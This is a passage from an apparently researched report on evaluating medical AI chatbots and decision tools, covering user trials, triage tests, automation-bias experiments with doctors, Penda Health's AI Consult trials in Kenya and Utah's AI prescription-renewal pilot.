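Trials with people are harder to run than automated tests, so Bean and colleagues checked whether automated tests would have revealed the same problem. They tested the models on 236 MedQA exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

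Exam questions come with the important facts already picked out, as did the question about the boy with diarrhoea. Many participants failed at this step. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's complaint and such a prepared case the "preformulation gap". It proposes scoring models on what they do before the case is clear, such as whether they ask the key questions first and whether they correct a patient's unsafe plan.

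Simulated patients did much better than the human participants. The team had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and instructed it to use lay language and keep its messages short. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

The test with simulated patients was too easy and a poor guide to which scenarios people would handle well. For identifying conditions, simulated patients' scores on a scenario had no relationship to people's scores. For choosing the level of care, the relationship was weak, and where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Real people differ in what they notice, what they think worth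 mentioning and whether they believe the reply, and running one model ten times reproduces little of that variation. Simulation can still expose a model that fails even with a cooperative patient.

### Objections to the trial

The models were old by the time the paper appeared. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it had retired the version tested, and that newer ones make far fewer mistakes on health questions and ask a follow-up question about six times as often. But Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by a GP who worked on the trial, says triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Improving the models' medical knowledge would have helped the participants little, since the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. More questions might help a lot, because a model that asks how a headache began can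 get details the user left out.

The participants' symptoms were invented, and Ethan Goh, who leads a research network at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, objects that people may talk differently about their own health. Someone in pain has more reason to give details and press for an answer than a participant earning £2.25, but may also be frightened and confused. The scenario also gave participants a tidier account of the symptoms than most patients could give. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to avoid putting sick people at risk, and acknowledge that this leaves out stress and urgency. The control group had the same scenarios, so it isn't obvious why invented symptoms would hurt the chatbot groups' results more.

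The participants had no training in how to question a chatbot. Training might have improved their messages, but most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom haven't had any either, and a product for the public has to work for them. Bean thinks the chatbot should ask the questions, as a doctor does.

The choice of control group matters more. For most people, the right comparison is between a chatbot and the whole web, including a good public health site, because they would otherwise search online. The comparison is less informative about people with no equivalent of the NHS website in their own language, who might gain more from a chatbot than the British participants did. Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the results, which they did much less in 2024, so the control group in a repeat of the trial would partly be using a language model too.

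### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health product, on 7 January 2026. Within seven weeks, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York had published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance. The product had to assign each version one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

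In 52% of the emergencies, the product advised less urgent care than the patient needed, each time telling the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. In borderline cases, the product was more likely to change its advice when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, though the new advice usually stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable.

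The 52% figure comes from 33 errors in 64 answers, which covered only four cases: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the product did not under-triage in any of its 128 answers. The 52% therefore applies to two conditions whose danger depends on how they develop, and it can't be used as an error rate for emergencies in general.

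OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect typical use, according to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this objection by giving the Mount Sinai cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompt, which required a single-letter answer and did not allow questions, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17% of answers. When the cases were in a patient's words, the figure was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a letter.

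The two language models that graded the free-text answers had placed every miss in the 24-to-48-hour category, but the advice was often more urgent than that. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. A four-point scale has no category for such an answer. A physician who reviewed a sample also disagreed with the Mount Sinai team's view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. An earlier version of the paper had suggested that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that as a general claim.

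Their results make the 52% figure look unreliable, but they don't show that the advice is safe. A patient told to be seen today may wait until the evening, and nobody has tested whether people follow conditional instructions correctly. Another Mount Sinai finding does not depend on grading. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people at risk of suicide. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the results had no bearing on the danger.

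The study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, does not want such products withdrawn. He told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real", because it can be hard to see a doctor.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Both triage tests measured the models' own judgement of urgency, the other weakness in the Oxford results. Neither involved users, so they cannot show whether people now get more out of a chatbot. The evidence of progress in judging urgency is mixed. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best model's accuracy was 78%. Taking the least urgent of several answers raised accuracy by four points, so in those cases the models seem to have erred mostly by recommending more urgent care than needed. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, the newer models got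 79% to 84% of the Mount Sinai cases right, depending on the format, but the comparison with Oxford's 56% is unreliable because the cases were different and the answer key was more lenient.

The best evidence about users comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study in which 13,917 Fitbit users described real symptoms to a chatbot based on the company's Gemini model. Researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four questioned the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. In a subset of 517 conversations, the AI's list contained the right diagnosis more often than lists by physicians who read the same transcript but could not ask their own questions.

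This is good evidence that interviewing users reduces how much they leave out. It is weaker evidence about accuracy in general, because Google was testing its own system and counted a list of five diagnoses as correct if the right one appeared anywhere in it. The right one was whatever diagnosis participants said a clinician had given them, and fewer than one in ten participants reported one.

Breda and colleagues did not measure the second loss, because they scored the AI's list and not what participants understood or did next. In the Oxford trial, people chose badly even when they had only about two suggestions to choose from. A model could therefore become excellent at interviewing users without making them any better at deciding whether to go to hospital.

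### What a required user test would look like

Bean and colleagues want developers and regulators to make tests with human users a foundation of evaluation before deployment. Products would be tested on scenarios first, then in more realistic conditions once they succeed. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest premarket safety requirements like those for medical devices. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard informatics professor quoted in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), says independent evaluation should be "routine, not optional". None of them specifies how well a product must perform to pass, but their studies suggest what the tests should contain.

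Participants should be members of the public without medical training, recruited by someone other than the developer. The sample should include enough people who have no regular doctor, read poorly or use another language that researchers can report their results separately, because they may have the most to gain and to lose. A test would need about 1,550 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices of care from 43% to 48%. That is over two and a half times as many as in the Oxford trial.

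**Comparison.** A randomly chosen control group should use whatever its members use now. The testers should also run the model alone on the same scenarios, to tell whether a poor result comes from the model or from the conversation. It is also useful to compare people's final answers with their own first guesses. A registered trial, whose entry Syfrah reproduces, will do this for laypeople using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and will also compare their answers with those of people using a search engine.

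The main outcome should be what the person decides to do, with under-triage and over-triage reported separately. Naming the condition matters less, because someone who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know the diagnosis. The test also needs many different emergencies, or it will have the same weakness as the Mount Sinai figure. Like NOHARM, it can still miss rare failures. Even if none of 300 people stays at home in an emergency scenario, the true rate of staying at home could be 1%. A reasonable pass mark would be that chatbot users miss no more emergencies than the control group, within a margin fixed in advance, and do better on at least one other outcome.

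In later stages, consenting people with real symptoms could use a product that passes, and researchers could follow up after two weeks, as in the Google study. They should ask everyone, including those who never saw a clinician, where they sought care and what happened.

The full test should be repeated whenever the product gets a new underlying model or changes how it questions people. Smaller updates could get a cheaper check like the one Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose, in which the model may ask questions and receives scripted answers. This would show whether the model had stopped asking about sudden onset, but not whether its explanations had become harder to follow.

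The first stage need not take years, since the Oxford team collected its data in under eight weeks. It paid its 1,298 participants about £2,900 in total. Doctors' time, recruitment and analysis cost extra, and a larger sample would cost more, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford it.

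## Doctors working with a model: trials of wrong advice and a Kenyan clinic network

A doctor can recognise mistakes that the members of the public in the Oxford trial had little chance of spotting, so most proposals for using language models safely in medicine put a clinician between the model and the patient. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) says clinicians should treat the models as assistants and always verify their output. According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs first.

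Toro-Tobon thinks this safeguard is weak and gives the example of a thyroid scan. An endocrinologist judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's output could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. To override it, the doctor has to write a justification for skipping the biopsy, and is liable for the delay if the tool was right. So disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, and can carry more risk for the doctor.

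### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can test whether doctors catch a model's mistakes by inserting errors into its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that a team led from Lahore University of Management Sciences ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 participants were registered doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

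The score rewarded reasoning as well as the final answer. The team's trial registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), gives doctors points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their top choice and sensible next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the top diagnosis was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

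These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the whole loss came from those three, it averaged about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages may include doctors who never saw the wrong advice.

The trial doesn't show how often such harm would happen in practice. A model that is wrong in half of all cases would be far worse than current ones, and 44 doctors working through written cases are a small sample in an artificial setting. The comparison group had correct advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better with no model at all.

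Older studies of other kinds of AI fill part of that gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with incorrect advice than unaided. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, reports a similar fall when clinicians used a systematically biased model. Their accuracy was only slightly higher when the model's predictions came with explanations (63.9%) than when they did not (61.7%).

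Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

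In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors didn't copy from the chatbot wholesale, but the result could also mean that they largely ignored it. The trial did not include planted errors, so it provides little evidence about what doctors do with a wrong answer.

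The Lahore team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light, averaged from the judgements of three language models from different families. The doctors with the extra cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The design can't separate the effect of the benchmark accuracy from that of the lights. The remedy also depends on the checking models detecting the error, and planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones, since several models could make the same natural error.

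### The arithmetic of human review

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, *JAMA*, 2024) argues that watchfulness is an unreliable defence and that designers have to support it. This concern grows as models get better. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns of a "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians who rarely see an error gradually stop looking for one. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, adds that time pressure and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval.

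The share of cases in which a model's error gets past reviewers is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a model errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 50 errors, reviewers catch 30, and 20 get through, or 2% of all cases.

| Situation | Model errs in | Reviewers catch | Errors that get through per 1,000 cases |
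|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| Reviewers tire | 5% | 30% | 35 |
| Model improves a little, reviewers relax | 3% | 20% | 24 |
| Model improves a lot, reviewers relax | 1% | 20% | 8 |
| Model improves a lot, reviewers stay alert | 1% | 60% | 4 |

A better model can therefore leave patients worse off for a while. If the model's error rate falls from 5% to 3% of cases, but reviewers relax and catch only a fifth of the errors, uncaught errors rise from 2% to 2.4% of cases. This cannot happen once the model errs in fewer than 2% of cases, because fewer errors would then get through than before even if reviewers caught none.

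Catching each error also takes more time. At the starting point, a reviewer catches one error in every 33 cases. With a 1% error rate and relaxed reviewers, that falls to one in every 500. If each review takes two minutes, the time needed to catch one error rises from about an hour to nearly 17 hours.

The 60% figure is an illustration and may be too high. In the Kenyan clinics that Sivanathan and colleagues discussed, clinicians fully rejected only 41% of harmful recommendations.

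Reviewers also change answers that were right. If the model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and reviewers wrongly change 3% of those, they introduce 28 or 29 new errors. Added to the 20 errors they missed, that is almost as many as the 50 the model would have made without review. When the model errs in only 1% of cases, wrongly changing 0.6% of its correct answers is enough to cancel the benefit of catching 60% of its errors. This calculation treats all errors as equal, though, and a reviewer who prevents one fatal dose but adds a few unnecessary blood tests has still done some good.

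This is the basis for an argument against routine review. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI systems alone can outperform people using the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. Physicians in the NOHARM study also scored below the leading models, even with AI's help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises an early trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. But all of these tests used written cases, where the reviewer and the model had the same information about the patient. In a clinic, the doctor can also see that the patient is grey and sweating. It is unknown how much this increases the share of errors that doctors catch, and a hospital that relies on review ought to measure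 it.

### A model that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a company that runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, the clinician makes the decisions and the model reviews them, which reverses the usual roles. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool, AI Consult, works. The clinician fills in the electronic record as usual. Each time he or she leaves an important field, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's identity. The instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The answer arrives in under three seconds on average and takes one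 of three forms:

- A green tick means that the model found nothing of concern.
- A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- A red pop-up marks a safety problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but may leave the decision unchanged.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

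Much of the design work went into the timing and thresholds of alerts. Clinicians had to click a button to run an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried checking the record only when the patient went to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward taking it back. Red alerts for gaps in the patient's history came up so often in testing that Penda loosened the threshold, since clinicians who see too many alerts stop reading them.

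### Fewer errors, and the support that made the difference

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The comparison covers nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For clinicians without it, the software ran in the background and recorded the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from.

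In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

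Most of the improvement came after the first month. In February clinicians could see the alerts but often did nothing about them, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, with an interval that included no effect. Penda then appointed respected colleagues in each clinic as coaches, discussed real cases in training sessions, and showed clinicians how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. At the start, both groups ended 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

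Korom and colleagues credit this support for much of the effect. Their evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, so the gain can't all be credited to the support. Still, it's hard to see how unread alerts could have helped anyone. The ranking is risky because it rewards clinicians for clearing red alerts even when the alerts are wrong. The Lahore trials show the danger of deferring to a model too readily, so an organisation that pushes staff to follow one must keep checking the quality of its advice.

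The study has other weaknesses. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded it, helped analyse it and selected the raters. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Such disagreement usually makes a real difference between groups harder to detect and rarely creates a false one. More seriously, the raters saw only the records. The tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, which can make care look better without changing it. This could explain part of the largest improvement, a 32% fall in history-taking errors, but it explains the fall in wrong prescriptions less convincingly.

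Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those who had seen a clinician with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and chance could easily explain the gap. About 60% of patients did not respond. Penda's safety reports included two deaths, one in each group, and the model had produced red alerts in both cases. One of the patients who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The infant died early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

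### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A larger study of AI Consult's effect on patients began four days after the previous one ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and followed 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the trial. Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit.

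The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, but after adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The raw and adjusted results can differ because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. The adjusted figure accounts for the clinic and the clinician and is the better estimate, but its 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have had no effect. The "23% decrease in treatment failures" reported by NPR refers to the adjusted odds, not to a fall in the number of patients whose treatment failed.

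The trial could have detected a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, says detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Records again improved, with six Kenyan family physicians more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. The tool made no clear difference to whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

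The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and did not follow 23%. The physicians judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Only 82 alerts were rated below "mostly safe and appropriate", so in at least 634 of the unjustified decisions a clinician did not properly act on sound advice.

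Doctors in Lahore trusted a model too much, while those in Nairobi more often made too little use of one. This may be partly because the Lahore doctors could read a complete recommendation before making up their minds, whereas the alerts in Nairobi interrupted people who had already decided and who, by Njeri's account, see five or six patients an hour. The trial also added no incentives for following the alerts, which may have weakened the tool's effect.

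The consequences of a failed review also differ. If a doctor misses a mistake in a plan drafted by a model, the mistake affects the patient's care, whereas a clinician who ignores a sound alert from AI Consult provides the same care as they would have without it.

### Perfect care, usual care or no care

Whether these results count for or against the tools depends on what they are compared with. No system meets a standard of perfect care, and neither does any clinician in the Nairobi study. People seldom defend that standard openly, but it is applied in practice when physicians are expected by law or by a hospital to catch whatever the model gets wrong. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), the management professor Christopher Myers calls the result "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that performance standards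 must allow for variation among human reviewers and the situations they face. A regulator who accepted that would test the clinician and the model together instead of assuming that the clinician will correct the model's errors.

Usual care is the right comparison where a clinician stays in charge, and both Nairobi studies used it, but it varies widely between places. Penda audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which Agweyu and colleagues think left less room for improvement than elsewhere. Penda had also used simpler software that gave reminders based on fixed rules. Along with other efforts to improve quality, these reminders raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. The rules covered only some common conditions, but a buyer should still ask whether a language model does better than good reminders, which a comparison with usual care alone can't show.

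For some people, the alternative to a model is no clinician at all. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's long-term proposal to evaluate some systems as independent tools for places with few medical resources. Requiring constant supervision there would amount to a ban because nobody is available to supervise.

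Evidence for such use is thin. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) found that models' answers to health questions scored higher than clinicians' answers, even in Kinyarwanda, the language of Rwanda. The clinicians' answers also cost over 500 times as much. But the study only rated answers, and every patient in the Nairobi studies saw a clinician. Lack of access is also only part of the problem. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. For these patients, the alternative to AI is poor care, and a tool that supports their clinician may help more than one meant to replace a clinician they lack.

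In the randomised trial, AI Consult's use of the model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. The four-cent figure excludes building and maintaining the software and coaching the staff, which may cost more.

### Which forms of review have evidence

"Human review" covers several arrangements, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The reviewer can form a judgement before seeing the model's answer. AI Consult works this way, because it comments only on what the clinician has already written. The improvement in the records is evidence for AI Consult as a whole, but neither Nairobi study compared this order with the reverse, so they can't show how much the order itself contributes. This order also saves less time than letting the model write first, and many hospitals buy these tools to save time.

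Another option is to direct attention to the cases most likely to contain an error. Both the second Lahore trial and AI Consult give this experimental support. In Nairobi, the colours tracked the quality of care. Raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert on the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended on yellow and 21% of those that ended on green. For treatment, one in three green visits still contained an error. The colours did not track errors in ordering tests. If staff learn to read green as "safe", selective alerts will create a new form of automation bias.

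Explanations are a third aid, and the FDA's exemption for decision support already relies on them, but studies conflict on whether they help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which used written radiology cases, found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. The biased-model study found no significant benefit, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations can sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

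Sampled audits evaluate a system without intervening in individual cases. Before expanding AI Consult, Penda's quality team examined 100 random cases from the earlier version and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The later review of 1,000 red alerts, by outside physicians, was large enough to find unsafe advice and estimate how often it occurred. In *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* (Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues, 2026), most clinicians who worried about errors or over-reliance favoured audits, but only 1.46% of the people invited to the survey completed it. An audit comes too late for the patients in the sample, so it suits uses where staff can still reverse a mistake.

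Hospitals could also use the Lahore method, planting known errors in practice cases to measure what share their own staff catch. Repeating the exercise after six months would show whether staff had become less attentive. The results would also help hospitals decide when a reviewer can safely check fewer cases, as in the phased physician review in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals.

No oversight design works if the reviewer lacks the means to act. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Time is the easiest to check. In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16 minutes on a visit, compared with 13 for those without it. If a hospital introduces review without allowing extra time for it, staff will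 have to skip part of their work.

### Loss of skill

Review also depends on reviewers who could do the work themselves, and regular use of a model might erode that ability. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, 51% of respondents worried about over-reliance. Moëll and Sand Aronsson give a plausible but hypothetical example of a physician who lets a model draft nearly all consultation notes and, some months later, struggles to set out an unusual case without it. Agweyu and colleagues cite an observational study at several colonoscopy centres that raised the possibility that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI. Such a study can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period, and spotting growths on a screen is a different skill from reasoning about a diagnosis.

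The Nairobi data suggest the opposite. At the start of the 2025 study, at least one part of the record was rated red on its first check in 45% of visits in the AI group. By the end, that had fallen to 35%, while the other group stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians were avoiding problems before the model flagged them, which Korom and colleagues interpret as learning. The clinicians may partly have learned what to write to avoid a red rating. The study lasted under three months, and the clinicians had the tool throughout, so it cannot show how they would manage without it.

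Clinicians probably keep their diagnostic skill better if they must commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer than if they edit the model's drafts, which mainly gives them practice in editing. Nobody has tested this over years with language models in these clinics, but the test would be simple. An organisation could switch the tool off for randomly chosen clinicians for a few weeks each year. Physicians who don't know which weeks those were could then compare the clinicians' work from those weeks with their work from before the tool was introduced.

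## Utah's trial of prescription renewal by AI

Utah has approved a plan to remove clinicians in stages from most decisions about renewing prescriptions, whereas a clinician made the final decision about every patient in the Lahore and Nairobi studies. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, could use its AI to renew prescriptions for residents with chronic conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved a programme in which an AI system legally takes part in such decisions. In August a physician was still approving every renewal, and the dispute is mostly about what evidence would justify ending that requirement.

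### The waiver

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah can suspend its own rules under SB 149, a 2024 statute that created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and lets it exempt companies from particular state requirements while they test AI products. Such a scheme is usually called a regulatory sandbox. A company applies with a deployment and safety plan. If the office approves, it grants a temporary waiver, collects data and reports to the legislature. Arizona, Delaware and Texas have similar programmes and could see similar disputes, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026).

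*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms of the trial. Despite the title, all parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months from signature and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription as agreed. It also promises not to discipline a physician merely for being named as the prescriber on a renewal for a patient the physician hasn't dealt with. Federal law still applies, and an injured patient can still sue. Doctronic must report every month on requests, complaints, any harm it learns of, and how often physicians agree with the AI. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

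### From request to renewal

For example, a patient's prescription for amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, may have run out. To renew it, she opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the bottle or an old label. The software reads the label, checks that the name matches hers and queries Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, her case goes to a physician.

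The chatbot confirms the patient's drug and dose, then asks what she takes it for, whether it is working and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about allergies, new illnesses, other medicines and supplements, and any laboratory tests she should have had. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a physician licensed in Utah. It refers her automatically if her case falls outside the guidelines, her information conflicts or her condition suggests a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system. The chatbot may not start a new drug or change a dose. Medical Economics (2026) reports a fee of $4.

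The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including contraceptives, vitamins, and treatments for diabetes, depression and asthma. It excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) that the list also excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the list, which includes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and metformin for diabetes. The memo itself mentions thyroid tests, and kidney tests for patients on metformin, as useful information that a full health record would contain.

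The office tightened the rules for some drugs after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and would be referred to a physician if any answer was worrying.

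Dispensing records also have gaps that a list of drugs cannot fix. A hospital may have told a patient to stop a medicine when she went home, while the pharmacy's data still show an active prescription. The chatbot will have this information only if she mentions it. The office considered requiring access to patients' health records, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage it, or offer a free telehealth appointment, and record why patients decline. It feared that a requirement would exclude people with no regular provider, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

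### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the event |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Two published accounts of these phases differ from the agreement. Medical Economics reported 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug, but the agreement specifies the first 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement requires.

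The agreement lists what Doctronic will measure, including the share of requests the AI approves and the rate at which physicians agree, but it sets no figure the company must reach. State officials have written that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on, which leaves the decision to their judgement.

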